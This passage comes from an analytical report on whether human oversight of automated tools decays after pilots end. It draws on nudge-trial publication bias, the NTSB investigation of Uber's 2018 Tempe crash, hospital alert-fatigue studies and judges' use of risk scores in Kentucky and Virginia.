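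Weak support, superficial use and an inflated first estimate could each explain part of the gap, but the data don't show how much each contributed. The evidence on records is a more reliable guide to AI oversight than the evidence on deaths. If a regulator or manager requires proof that a person reviewed each output, the organisation will probably produce it for nearly every output, as Ontario's hospitals did, but that proof will be weak evidence of how carefully anyone looked.

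### When the first estimate was too high

A programme can also seem to get worse after its early trials because people saw only the best of those trials. Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos (2022) found a large example in research on nudges, which are small changes to how officials or companies present a choice, such as a reminder or a simpler letter. In *RCTs to Scale*, they compared nudge trials in academic journals with 126 trials, covering 23 million people, by two American "nudge units" that work with government. The published nudges raised the share of people who took the desired action by an average of 8.7 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points for the nudge units' trials.

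Nudges had five-sixths less effect in the nudge units' trials than in the academics' trials, but little of that difference seems to come from ordinary officials taking over. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of it to selective publication, which happens when researchers write up, and journals accept, mainly the trials that found an effect. Most of the rest came from differences in the nudges themselves. Academics more often dealt with people face to face, while the nudge units mostly sent letters and emails.

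Figures in the 2020 working-paper version of *RCTs to Scale* show how selection produces such a gap. The typical academic trial had 484 people in each treatment group and could reliably detect only effects of 6.3 points or more. By the usual formula, its result had to reach about 4.4 points to be statistically significant.

Suppose the true effect was 1.4 points everywhere. Among trials small enough to need a 4.4-point result for significance, about 9% would get one by luck, and their average result would be about 5.5 points. If journals published only those trials, readers would see an effect about four times too large, even though every researcher had measured it honestly. The typical nudge-unit trial had about 10,000 people in each group and needed a result of only 0.6 points to be significant. Nearly all trials of that size would reach that threshold, so leaving out the rest would barely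 change the average.

The published record shows signs of this kind of selection. More than four times as many academic papers had a best result just above the usual significance threshold as just below it. DellaVigna and Linos estimated that a trial with no significant result is only about a tenth as likely to be published as one with a significant result. The nudge units kept a report of every trial, and their results showed no such jump at the threshold.

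Selective publication is a different problem from later decline and needs a different remedy. In the example, a second trial at the same site would find 1.4 points again, because nothing got worse. Bringing back the original researchers would not restore the missing points. The nudge-unit trials that involved university academics had a smaller average effect (1.0 point) than those of the unit that worked without them (1.7 points). Ordinary conditions may still have reduced the effects, since the nudge units reported that tighter institutional constraints kept them further from their ideal designs. The nudge units also did not repeat the academics' nudges exactly, so the comparison can't show what happens to any particular nudge when it expands.

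The same thing could happen with a human check. After Ontario's hospitals introduced the checklist, complications fell significantly at six of them and rose significantly at three. If only those six had reported their results, the checklist would have looked like a success.

The results of published pilots of AI oversight, especially small ones, probably need a similar downward adjustment, because a company or hospital has more reason to publicise a pilot in which reviewers caught most of the errors. An organisation that runs a single pilot and looks at its own result, good or bad, doesn't have this selection problem, though its result may still be good by chance.

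### Uber's second operator

Uber's self-driving division tested modified Volvo SUVs on public roads in Tempe, Arizona. On the night of 18 March 2018, one struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. The car was driving itself, with an operator in the driver's seat to supervise it. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigated the crash and published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

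Until the autumn of 2017, each Uber test car carried two people. One sat in the driver's seat and watched the road, ready to take over. The other sat beside them with a laptop and noted anything unusual. In September and October 2017, Uber gave both jobs to the person in the driver's seat. It had installed a tablet that made the notes easier to enter, and having one person per car allowed it to run more cars.

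The NTSB accepted that the tablet simplified the task, but found that the remaining operator still had more to do than before and now had to look away from the road to do it. When Uber removed the second person, it also lost a backup who might spot a hazard and whose presence reminded the driver to pay attention.

On the night of the crash, the operator's phone was streaming a television show, and the operator spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards it. The car's sensors detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never correctly identified her. Uber had designed the system not to brake in an emergency if braking could only make the crash less severe, and relied on the operator to step in. According to the NTSB, an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash, but this operator looked up about one second before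 impact.

#### Cameras that supervisors rarely checked

Every Uber car had a camera pointing inwards, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had ever reviewed video of the operator in the crash. That operator had a clean disciplinary record and had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

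An organisation that logs its reviewers' work could make the same mistake. During a pilot, someone reads the logs and the reviewers know it. Afterwards the software may keep recording, so the arrangement looks unchanged, but reviewers may work out that nobody reads the logs any more.

The NTSB concluded that the operator's prolonged distraction was a typical effect of complacency, and that Uber had not adequately recognised or controlled that risk. It also found that losing the second operator made the company's weak supervision more harmful. However, the operator was growing more familiar with the route as staffing shrank, having completed it 73 times with the car driving itself, so the investigation can't show how much each change contributed. The 18 phone violations can't separate the two effects either, because they span the periods with two operators and with one, and the NTSB does not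 say how many fell in each.

It is also a single crash, with no comparison group. A colleague in the next seat would probably have noticed a television show, but nobody can know whether that would have saved the pedestrian. The investigators also criticised Uber's braking design and safety culture, and Arizona's oversight of testing.

Even with those limits, this case is the closest to overseeing AI. The operator's job was to watch a system that usually worked and intervene when it didn't, much like a person "on the loop". Most people who review AI-written text have longer than a few seconds, so the same lapse would often do less damage. But the staffing decision could easily recur, because an organisation that has bought a tool to save labour has an obvious reason to ask whether it still needs two reviewers. Uber also made its cut during testing, so results from its two-person crews in the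 summer of 2017 would have been out of date by the winter, although the programme had the same name and was still using test cars on public roads.

Uber resumed testing in December 2018, again with two people in each car. It also added a camera system that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds and sends a report to a supervisor. The NTSB judged that these changes began to address the problem, but it did not measure how much more attentive the operators became.

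### Whether anyone has randomised staffing or funding

None of these studies randomly assigned staff or money to the people overseeing an AI system, and it is unclear whether any other study has. The MASAI mammography trial came fairly close, but it removed a reader and added AI support at the same time, so it can't show the effect of removing a reader alone. The flight simulation by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh isolated the effect of extra tasks, but only over two hours.

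A direct test would keep the AI system the same and vary only the number of reviewers or the time they have. Without such a test, an organisation that plans to cut either after a pilot cannot reliably predict from these cases how many more errors its reviewers will miss. It can avoid guessing by running the pilot with the staff and budget it expects to have later.

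## Records of how clinicians respond to alerts over months and years

Hospital software logs the warnings and reminders it shows to clinicians, and often what the clinician did next. These logs cover hundreds of clinicians over months or years of ordinary work. They are useful for detecting a slow decline in how clinicians respond to alerts, but they rarely show whether a response was right.

### How an alert works and what counts as accepting it

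An alert comes from a rule or statistical model that runs inside the electronic health record, the software clinicians use to read charts and order treatment. When a doctor prescribes a drug, the software compares the order with the patient's age, allergies and other drugs, and shows a warning if it finds a conflict. Reminders about care the patient is due for, such as a vaccine, usually appear when a clinician opens the chart. Some alerts block the screen until the clinician responds, while others appear within the page, where the clinician can ignore them.

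Researchers define acceptance in different ways. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, 2017) counted a reminder as accepted if the clinician clicked "accept" or opened the set of orders it suggested. Cha, Jung and colleagues (*Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate*, 2020) studied a hospital in Seoul where drug warnings require no response, so they counted an override whenever the doctor left the order unchanged. Murad, Tsugawa and colleagues (*Distinct components of alert fatigue in physicians' responses*, 2022) studied a depression alert at the University of California, Los Angeles and counted a click on any of its options.

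A Seoul doctor who reads a warning carefully and decides the drug is still the best choice is therefore counted as overriding it, while a UCLA doctor who clicks a button without reading is counted as complying.

Override rates are usually high, and Ancker's team cites a range of 49 to 96% from an earlier review. The common explanation is alert fatigue, in which clinicians who receive too many alerts, or too many irrelevant ones, dismiss even important alerts.

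### What a falling acceptance rate can mean

Suppose a doctor receives 100 alerts a month, of which 30 deserve action. The table shows two ways the acceptance rate could fall from 50% to 30%.

| | First month | Later, with better filtering | Later, with less attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful alerts accepted, of 30 | 27 | 27 | 15 |
| Useless alerts accepted, of 70 | 23 | 3 | 15 |
| Acceptance rate | 50% | 30% | 30% |

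A doctor who has become better at filtering alerts loses nothing by no longer acting on 20 useless ones, but one who is paying less attention now misses half the useful ones.

The override rate can also change because the alerts change. *Effect of knowledgebase transition of a clinical decision support system* describes an emergency department where the override rate rose from 60.8% to 67.4% when a new database of rules replaced the old one. The share of orders that set off an alert fell from 62.2% to 8.3% for the painkiller ketorolac and rose from 1.8% to 12.9% for the antibiotic ceftriaxone. The doctors were responding to a different set of warnings, so the higher override rate doesn't show that they had become less attentive.

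Improvements can mislead in the same way. Ancker and colleagues cite a hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after it retired irrelevant alerts. The rate could have fallen this much without any change in the pharmacists' behaviour. If they had been overriding 930 of every 1,000 alerts, and the hospital removed 500 that they always overrode, they would still override 430 of the remaining 500, or 86%.

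### A fall over 36 weeks

Embi and Leonard studied an alert that asked doctors to consider patients for a clinical trial in *Evaluating alert fatigue over time to EHR-based clinical trial alerts* (2012). They randomly assigned 178 physicians to receive the alert and logged the responses for 36 weeks. Physicians responded to about 50% of alerts at first and 35% at the end, according to *Study: Clinical Trial Alerts in EHRs Have Limitations*, a trade-press report on the paper in Health Data Management.

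The response rate fell by 2.7% in each successive two-week period. Ancker's paper gives the same figure as a weekly decline, but a short calculation shows that this can't be right:

- 18 two-week falls: 50% × 0.973¹⁸ ≈ 31%
- 36 weekly falls: 50% × 0.973³⁶ ≈ 19%

Embi and Leonard put the final rate between 30% and 40%, which rules out the weekly figure. According to the trade-press report, the decline eventually levelled off, which may be why the rate ended at 35% rather than 31%. The 2.7% must also be a percentage of the current rate, because 18 drops of 2.7 percentage points would have left almost no responses.

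Referrals to the trial fell much further, from about 33% to 9%. If both rates are shares of all alerts, the share of responses that led to a referral fell from about two-thirds to about a quarter. A hospital that tracked only whether doctors responded to alerts would have missed most of the change.

The steeper fall in referrals could mean that doctors were paying less attention, if declining a referral was the quickest way to clear the alert. It could also have happened because doctors had already referred the suitable patients who were willing to take part, or had learned who would turn out to be ineligible.

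Random assignment determined which doctors received the alert, but the comparison of the same doctors in week 1 and week 36 has no control group, so it can't establish what caused the decline. The decline was steeper among community physicians than among university physicians, although that difference was barely significant (p = 0.049).

### No clear fall for six new reminders

Ancker and colleagues examined records from 112 primary care clinicians at a network of health centres in and around New York City, from January 2010 to June 2013. They tested two explanations of alert fatigue: overload, in which clinicians receive too much information to pick out what matters, and desensitisation, their term for habituation to a repeated alert. A hospital should cut the number of uninformative alerts if it thinks overload is the cause, but might retire old alerts or change how they look if it thinks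 the cause is desensitisation.

The researchers tested for desensitisation using new reminders that had run for at least six months and had reached at least ten clinicians five or more times each. Six reminders qualified, with data from 46 clinicians. Acceptance peaked early and then fell for only one, a flu vaccination reminder for patients over 65. The researchers think it fell because patients seen late in the season had already had the vaccine elsewhere. Acceptance of two others rose slowly for six months and then slowly declined, and the remaining three had no clear pattern.

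The evidence for overload was stronger. For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given reminder (95% confidence interval 18 to 40%). Acceptance was also 10% lower for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of repeats, which the study defined as reminders the same clinician had already received for the same patient that year.

These figures compare clinicians with one another, so they don't show that adding reminders causes acceptance to fall. Low acceptance could instead lead to more reminders. If a clinician ignores a reminder that a patient needs a test, the patient still needs the test at the next visit, and the reminder will probably appear again. Clinicians who accept few reminders would then receive more of them, including more repeats, even if the number of reminders had no effect on their attention.

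If repeats reduce acceptance, a short pilot of a whole reminder system will overstate later acceptance. Few patients return within the first few weeks, so nearly every reminder is new. Over a year, about 26% of the typical clinician's reminders were repeats. If each five-point rise in the percentage of repeats cuts acceptance by 10%, going from no repeats to 26% would cut it by about 42%.

The number of patients or visits a clinician had in a year made no difference. These counts measure how much a clinician worked at the organisation, and the study had no data on how rushed each visit was. The result therefore doesn't contradict the laboratory finding that people monitor less well when other tasks compete for their attention.

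### Why the two studies could differ

Embi and Leonard used alerts to ask doctors to help with research, and the supply of suitable patients could run out. Most of Ancker's reminders were instead for care that could benefit the patient being seen, and new patients kept becoming due for it.

The starting points differed too. The New York clinicians had been using the same record system since 2003, and each typically received more than 4,000 reminders a year. The six new reminders were added to more than 90 others, and clinicians may have treated them like the rest from the first day. The typical clinician accepted about 19% of all reminders over the study period, with little change from year to year. Any large decline could have happened before the records begin.

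Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of drug warnings, so acceptance had almost no room to fall further. Nurse practitioners accepted 0.9% and physicians 0.2%, so a pilot's result could also depend heavily on which profession takes part.

A low starting rate also makes a decline harder to detect. A fall from 50% to 35% and a fall from 20% to 14% are both relative reductions of 30%. By the usual sample-size formula, a study needs about 170 alerts at the start of the period and again at the end to have an 80% chance of detecting the larger drop, and about 610 each time for the smaller one. In practice it would need more, because alerts answered by the same clinician are not independent. A new reminder could qualify for Ancker's analysis after only 50 appearances.

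The published slopes are imprecise. If they are monthly, as the data were, they range from a 17% rise per month to a 29% fall. Embi and Leonard's decline works out at about 6% a month, well inside that range. Ancker's team found no evidence of a general decline for new reminders, but their data can't rule out one as fast as Embi and Leonard's.

### A steady alert that later declined

Murad and colleagues tracked how 418 physicians at UCLA responded to an alert in 55,649 visits over 41 months. The alert appeared, without interrupting the doctor, when a patient's questionnaire answers suggested at least mild depression.

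For the first 17 months, physicians responded to the depression alert at a steady 50 to 60% of these visits. In June 2019, nearly two years into the record, the average number of other alerts at the same visit doubled from 0.6 to 1.2. Responses to the depression alert then fell gradually over many months. The fall began before a major software upgrade in November 2019 and California's Covid shutdown in March 2020, so neither event can have started it.

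The number of alerts a doctor had seen recently mattered more than the number at the current visit. After adjustment for differences between doctors and between patients, doctors who had seen fewer than 125 alerts in the previous 90 days, not counting drug warnings, responded 39% of the time, compared with 20% for those who had seen more than 720. Doctors who had seen between 125 and 333 responded slightly more often than those who had seen the fewest.

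This is better evidence than Ancker's that doctors respond less when they get more alerts. The result held when the researchers compared each doctor's visits only with that doctor's other visits, so naturally unresponsive doctors can't explain it. But the analysis did not adjust for the calendar date. If something else reduced responses from late 2019 onwards, such as a new habit of recording depression elsewhere in the chart, the rising number of alerts would have appeared to be the cause.

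Some of the filtering was sensible. The odds of a response rose by about 5% for each extra point on the depression questionnaire, and were 27% lower if the patient's chart already listed depression. If the doctors were recalibrating, their responses should have fallen mainly for patients with mild symptoms or an existing diagnosis. The published results don't compare how responses changed over time in these groups.

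Individual physicians also varied widely around the average. A quarter responded to 7% of alerts or fewer, and another quarter responded to at least 72%. A pilot that happened to recruit mainly from either group would have been a poor guide to how the other physicians responded.

### More overrides after a year, and less time after two months

Cha and colleagues analysed 2.7 million drug warnings shown to 993 doctors at a hospital in Seoul over 18 months. The period began in July 2016, soon after the hospital launched a new record system. Doctors overrode 61.9% of the warnings. The override rate began to rise in the twelfth month, and the average doctor's rate was 4.9 percentage points higher in the last six months than in the first twelve.

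The study included only doctors who prescribed in every month, so staff turnover can't explain the rise, but a change in the alerts could. The hospital updated its database of rules monthly, and the number of alerts also rose after the first year. The researchers concede that a change to the rules might have influenced the result. The emergency department that switched databases had a larger increase, of 6.6 points. Cha's team did not assess whether the overrides were appropriate.

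*Evaluating the Impact of Interruptive Alerts within a Health System* (2019) measured how long clinicians at Duke University's health system spent on a new alert for patients with uncontrolled blood pressure. The alert asked the clinician to choose or type an explanation. The median time was 10 seconds in each of the first two months, then 6 seconds from the third month until the end of the study.

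Familiarity could explain all of this, since people choose faster when they know the options. The researchers could not tell whether the shorter time affected patients' treatment. They were more suspicious of alerts that clinicians closed in under 2 seconds, which made up 26% of inpatient alerts, and thought clinicians probably closed many of these out of habit. An evaluator could reasonably treat a fall from 10 seconds to 6 as a reason to examine the answers, but not as evidence that they got worse.

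### What junior doctors describe

Interviews can provide details that alert logs omit. Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues interviewed 20 junior doctors in three Australian states for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026). Participants described reading alerts properly at first, then recognising them by title or colour and dismissing them without reading further. Some felt anxious about alerts early on and became complacent later.

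Several doctors said that changing roles or making a mistake themselves broke the habit, but that it was likely to return. One described becoming desensitised again after a long period in which nothing went wrong. In the life-support simulation by Manzey and colleagues, students who had seen the aid fail were still checking carefully after 20 correct diagnoses. The doctors' accounts suggest that such caution can wear off over a longer period at work, which an experiment lasting a few hours could not show.

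Some of the more senior participants, however, said they felt less fatigue than when they were new, because they now understood the alerts and could respond with less effort. One recalled often choosing "advice ignored" as a junior without really understanding why. Participants also said some alerts they dismissed quickly were still useful, because a glance was enough to prompt a thought.

Interviews with twenty volunteers can't show how common any of this is, and people who agree to discuss alerts may have stronger feelings about them than their colleagues do. The interviews are most useful as evidence that a clinician who dismisses an alert quickly may have thought about it briefly or not at all.

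### Measuring alert fatigue

Researchers have studied alert fatigue for years without agreeing on how to recognise it. In *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that gave a working definition or measure. That review measured fatigue by the number of alerts, which assumes that more alerts cause fatigue rather than testing whether they do. Ten of the 22 reported override rates, but only three reported how often overrides were appropriate or inappropriate.

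Ray and colleagues propose measuring alert fatigue as a statistically significant and sustained fall in the rate of appropriate responses from an earlier baseline, after controlling for other influences. They present this as a hypothesis that needs testing.

The proposal would distinguish the two doctors in the table above. If an appropriate response means accepting a useful alert or dismissing a useless one, the doctor who filters better rises from 74 appropriate responses per 100 alerts to 94, while the inattentive doctor falls from 74 to 70. The inattentive doctor's score falls so little, despite missing 15 useful alerts instead of 3, because dismissing more useless alerts makes up for most of the loss. Evaluators would do better to report responses to useful and useless alerts separately, for the same reason that overall accuracy was a poor measure of oversight.

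Someone also has to decide which alerts deserved action. Ancker's team couldn't do this for the more than one million alerts in its study, but reviewing a random sample each quarter would take much less work.

If a hospital takes its baseline from a closely observed pilot, a later fall in responses will reflect the end of that observation as well as any fatigue. If clinicians already ignore most alerts when the hospital adds a new one, as they may have done in New York, their responses to it could be poor from the start, with no decline to measure. The hospital would still want to know about that, whether or not it counts as fatigue.

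### Alerts from machine learning

Newer alerts use machine learning, in which software learns from past patients' records instead of following rules that experts wrote. Many are designed to detect sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, before staff notice it. These alerts are more like the AI tools that hospitals are now piloting than vaccination reminders are, but there is less evidence on how clinicians' responses to them change over time.

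*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* reports how nurses responded to alerts from the COMPOSER model from December 2022 to April 2023. They closed 5.9% of alerts without acknowledging them, and their responses stayed consistent over the five months. More than half the time, they chose an option stating that they would notify a doctor immediately.

This is a good result, but the system sent only 1.65 alerts per nurse per month, or about eight over the whole period. The reviewer in the earlier numerical example stopped checking after 91 clean cases, and a nurse would need more than four and a half years to see that many alerts. The low volume may be why responses held up. If so, COMPOSER shows how to avoid alert fatigue, but it isn't evidence of how nurses would respond to far more alerts. The acknowledgements also don't show whether nurses did what they said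 they intended to do.

Staff at one large American health system acknowledged only 13% of alerts from a widely used sepsis model in 2023, according to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026). Because this figure covers a single year, it can't show whether the response rate had fallen or had always been low. The commentary also states that the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and produced many false alarms, so staff may have had good reason to ignore its alerts.

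Other recent studies don't track how clinicians' responses to alerts change over time. *Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow* (2026) compares deaths, antibiotic use and other results before and after clinicians could see a sepsis model. It covers only about four months of use and doesn't report how clinicians responded. *Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (2026), a study of several Korean hospitals, did not directly measure whether staff acknowledged or followed the alerts. Patients in such studies might do better even if staff respond to fewer alerts each month, as long as they still act on the important ones.

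A planned trial of a similar cardiac-arrest alert will examine compliance. Under its protocol, *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (2026), hospitals will start using the alert at different times, so researchers could separate the effect of months of use from the effect of the calendar date. But the trial will also provide continuing education to encourage timely responses. If hospitals stop that education afterwards, a steady response rate during the trial won't show whether clinicians will keep responding at that rate.

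### How long a pilot would have to run

The records differ greatly in when a change became visible:

| Record | What changed | How far | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Evaluating the Impact of Interruptive Alerts within a Health System* | Median time on a new alert | 10 to 6 seconds | Third month |
| Embi and Leonard | Responses to a recruitment alert | 50% to 35% | Gradually over 36 weeks |
| Cha and colleagues | Overrides of drug warnings | Up 4.9 points | After about 12 months |
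| Murad and colleagues | Responses to a depression alert | Gradual fall from 50–60% | After about 21 months |
| Ancker and colleagues | Acceptance of six new reminders | No clear general fall | At least six months of data |

A five-week pilot, like Stanford's trial of drafted messages, would have shown very little of this decline. At the pace in Embi and Leonard's study, the response rate would have fallen from 50% to about 47% by the end of the fifth week. The pilot's average would have been about 48%, more than a third higher than the 35% that doctors reached after 36 weeks. An evaluator would have needed more than 4,000 alerts at each end of the pilot to have a good chance of detecting the three-point fall. At the same pace, the rate would have fallen to about 35% by the end of a six-month pilot.

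A pilot in Seoul would have had to run for well over a year to show the rise in overrides, and even then it could not have distinguished fatigue from a change in the rules. An 18-month pilot at UCLA would have shown a popular alert with no sign of decline, but it would have ended before the competing alerts that probably weakened it were introduced.

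## Records from courts and welfare agencies

The longest of the hospital records covers about three and a half years. Court records cover longer periods, and researchers could follow Virginia judges' use of one kind of risk score for nearly two decades. These scores estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime or miss a court date, and judges receive them as advice, much as doctors receive alerts. In both Kentucky and Virginia, judges seem to have drifted back towards their old habits rather than come to accept whatever the tool produces.

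### How a score reaches a judge

After an arrest in Kentucky, a court employee called a pretrial officer has 24 hours to interview the defendant in jail. According to Kentucky Pretrial Services' *Pretrial Reform in Kentucky* (2013), the officer checks the answers, looks up the defendant's criminal record and completes an assessment that rates the defendant's risk as low, moderate or high. The officer recommends releasing low-risk defendants before trial without money bail, a sum the defendant must pay to leave jail. The officer recommends releasing most others under supervision, also without payment. The judge can follow the recommendation or demand money anyway.

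Virginia uses a score later in the process, when judges sentence people for drug, theft or fraud offences. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) describes how a probation officer or prosecutor adds up points for factors such as age, employment and criminal record. The judge receives a cover sheet with a recommended range of sentences. The officer ticks a box below the range if the score is low enough to recommend "diversion", meaning probation or a shorter jail term instead of the usual sentence. A judge who goes outside the range must explain why in writing, but the tick only widens the range, so a judge can ignore it without giving a reason.

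Other officials exercise discretion before the judge does. *Overriding (In)justice* (Riley, 2024) documents that pretrial officers sometimes override the tool's recommendation themselves. In Virginia, only about 70% of the defendants who seemed eligible for the nonviolent-offence score received one. Gaps in the data explain part of the shortfall, but staff also appear to skip the form more often when the prosecutor has already agreed a sentence. Judges' decisions therefore show only part of how a court uses its tool.

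### What two evaluations of Kentucky's law would have found

Kentucky courts have used some kind of algorithm in bail decisions since the 1970s. In 2011 the state made the risk assessment mandatory, with release without money bail as the default for low- and moderate-risk defendants. The law professor Megan Stevenson examined the effects in a 2018 study of more than one million criminal cases. The Intercept (2020) reported that the share of people released without posting bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the change. By the beginning of 2016, more than half of that gain had disappeared. Stevenson told the reporter that judges "were going back to their prior ways".

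An evaluator would have found a gain of about 13 points after six months, but less than 6.5 points nearly five years after the law. Both measurements would have been correct, but using the first to predict the later gain would have overstated it by a factor of at least two.

Even the early figure overstated how much the law helped defendants, because many people who no longer had to pay bail would probably have paid it and gone home. *Roadblock to Reform*, an American Constitution Society report by Stevenson and the economist Jennifer Doleac, puts the rise in total release among low- and moderate-risk defendants at only 4 percentage points, from 63% to 67%. Total release would have risen by 37 points if judges had always followed the recommendations. The median judge released only 37% of these defendants without money bail, overruling the default about two-thirds of the time.

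The *Kentucky Pretrial Services Legislative Impact Report* (2012), the state's own evaluation after a year, found that "pretrial failures" decreased as more defendants left jail under supervision. Comparing one year with the next can't establish that the law caused the decrease. A one-year evaluation also couldn't have shown how much of the change in judges' behaviour would last.

The rule is still in force, but much of its early effect has faded. *Kentucky Pretrial Services Overview*, a court official's slide deck (Darcy, 2026), still lists the statute containing the rule as one of the two main laws on pretrial release. An inspector who checked only whether the rule was in force and whether officers were completing the assessments would have found nothing wrong.

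#### A six-month evaluation of the next tool

In July 2013 Kentucky replaced its risk assessment with the Public Safety Assessment, a tool from the Arnold Foundation, a philanthropic organisation. The foundation's evaluation, *Results from the First Six Months of the Public Safety Assessment* (2014), described the outcome as "truly remarkable". Courts had released 70% of defendants before trial, up from an average of 68% over the previous four years, while the rearrest rate among released defendants fell from 10% to 8.5%.

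The four-year average is an awkward baseline because it covers about two years before the 2011 law and two years after it. Suppose judges released 66% of defendants before the law and 70% afterwards. The average would be 68%, and a new tool that changed nothing would appear to have raised the release rate by two percentage points. The foundation's figures can't rule this out. Year-by-year figures would have shown whether the rate rose when the tool arrived or earlier.

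Six months was also a short time to count arrests. Some cases were still open, so those defendants could still be arrested before trial. The foundation acknowledged this and expected the final reduction in arrests to be between 10% and 15%, instead of the 15% in its headline result. An early evaluation can therefore look too favourable because some of the failures haven't happened yet.

### Other explanations for Kentucky's decline

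Stevenson attributes the fading effect to judges returning to old habits. The scores were not new, so the simplest novelty explanation, that a new tool briefly caught judges' attention, fits poorly. Albright (2023) studied Kentucky bail decisions from 2011 to 2013, when the recommendations judges received changed but the predictions stayed the same, and found that the recommendations affected decisions on their own. The effect that faded in Kentucky may therefore have been the judges' response to a new rule.

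The mix of cases that judges saw also changed between 2013 and 2017, as Kentucky phased in a programme that released some defendants without a judge's decision, according to Albright (2025). Imagine 100 defendants, of whom 40 face minor charges and 60 face more serious ones. Judges release 36 of the first group and 24 of the second without money bail, or 60% overall. The programme then releases 20 of the defendants facing minor charges. Even if judges treat the remaining defendants exactly as before, releasing 18 of the 20 with minor charges and 24 of the 60 with more serious ones, their overall rate drops to 52.5%.

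But if the statistics include the 20 automatic releases, the overall rate rises to 62%. The Intercept's figure is for "people released without having to post bail", which seems to include them. If so, the automatic programme would have hidden part of the judges' retreat instead of creating it.

Under the programme, automatic release raised the share of eligible defendants released before trial by 13.7 percentage points and cut their hours in detention by 42%, according to an earlier version of the study (Albright, 2022). The gap between 13.7 points and the 4 points under the 2011 law suggests that judges' decisions limited what the recommendations achieved, but it is only a rough guide because the two programmes covered different defendants.

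The change of tool in 2013 is harder to dismiss as an explanation for the decline. If the new assessment rated fewer people low or moderate risk, officers would have recommended unconditional release less often. The Intercept says the effect of the 2011 law wore off "quickly", which suggests that the decline began under the old tool, but the last published figure is from early 2016, well after the switch.

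Politics could have pushed judges the same way. Kentucky elects its trial judges, and Stevenson and Doleac argue in their report for the American Constitution Society that judges fear a reputation for being soft on crime. The legislature was also getting tougher, as indicated by the title of the Kentucky Center for Economic Policy's *Kentucky General Assembly Has Passed Six Times as Many Laws Increasing Incarceration*. But judges also faced elections before 2011, so elections alone can't explain a jump followed by a decline. A series of alarming cases might explain the decline. The sociologist Sino Esthappan cites research in which judges became more likely to make harsher decisions than the scores recommended after police arrested a released defendant from an unrelated case for a violent crime. If a few such cases occurred each year, and judges only partly relaxed after each one, release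 rates would gradually fall.

Judges may also have concluded that the scores didn't help. Their experience is a poor guide to this, because they hear about released defendants who commit crimes but can't observe what jailed defendants would have done if free. The assessment that Kentucky adopted in 2013 did rank people usefully. Among released defendants, 3% of those with the lowest score were arrested for new crimes before trial, compared with 23% of those with the highest.

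Finally, some of the judges who heard cases in 2016 were probably not on the bench in 2011. If the newer judges followed the recommendations less often, the statewide average could fall even if the original judges did not change their behavior. Stevenson's explanation is plausible but unproven without a comparison limited to judges who served throughout the period.

### Virginia's score after the first two years

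Virginia began using its risk score for nonviolent offences statewide in July 2002. Low-risk defendants tend to get lighter sentences anyway, so to isolate the effect of the recommendation, Stevenson and Doleac compared defendants who scored just below the cutoff for diversion with those who scored just above it. The two groups are nearly identical, so any difference in their sentences should come from the recommendation. Defendants just below the cutoff were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter.

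To look for a trend, they repeated the comparison in overlapping two-year periods. The difference in sentence length was largest in years one and two, smaller in years two and three, and statistically indistinguishable from zero in most later periods.

A two-year pilot, long by most standards, would here have measured the score's influence at its peak and missed the later decline. Stevenson and Doleac suggest two explanations. The tool may have been prominent at first because it was new and training sessions reminded people to use it, or judges may have tried it and found it unhelpful.

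The second measure, the share of defendants rated low-risk whom judges diverted, also fell, from 45–50% in the early years to 35–40% by 2017. This series is weaker evidence because it starts with a 1998 pilot in six judicial circuits, which used a different version of the tool and whose judges may have been more enthusiastic about using it. Diversion could also have fallen because judges became harsher towards all defendants.

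The comparison at the cutoff avoids the second problem, since a general move towards harsher sentences should affect people on both sides of the line. But two years of cases near the cutoff is a small sample, so there could be a modest effect even if the estimate is indistinguishable from zero. The state also raised the cutoff by three points in July 2004, just as the estimate began to shrink. Stevenson and Doleac say the change affected too few defendants for them to assess its impact.

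Political pressure is a less convincing explanation here than in Kentucky. Virginia's legislature appoints judges for eight-year terms, and in 2009 it formally began to consider how often they comply with the sentencing guidelines. But when a defendant's box is ticked, diversion and an ordinary sentence within the range both count as compliance. So the 2009 change gave judges no reason to ignore the score, and the score's influence had already faded years earlier.

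### Whether less use meant worse decisions

If judges had good reasons to reject the recommendations, using the score less could have improved their decisions. Virginia's score was a weak predictor, accounting for less than 2% of the variation in who committed another felony. Still, among defendants who avoided jail, the riskiest tenth reoffended about 14 percentage points more often than the safest tenth. Stevenson and Doleac built a more sophisticated model from similar information, and it did little better. A judge who stopped consulting the score gave up a little information, some of which was already in the case file.

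The score was also designed for a narrower goal than the judges had. Being under 30 added 13 points, more than the 9 points for having been in an adult jail or prison five or more times. Many judges consider young people less responsible for their crimes, so they diverted defendants under 23 more often than older ones with the same score and recommended sentence. After the score was introduced, young defendants' risk of incarceration rose by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. It rose by 15 points in a simulation in which every judge followed the tool. People who think youth should reduce punishment would call that difference a success of oversight, while people who want only to prevent crime might call it a failure.

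There is less evidence that judges were spotting the tool's errors. If they had departed from the score because they knew more about a defendant's risk, their departures should have matched the researchers' alternative estimate of that risk. Stevenson and Doleac found no such relationship. Judges might still have noticed facts that neither model contained, such as a defendant's conduct in court, but the data don't support this.

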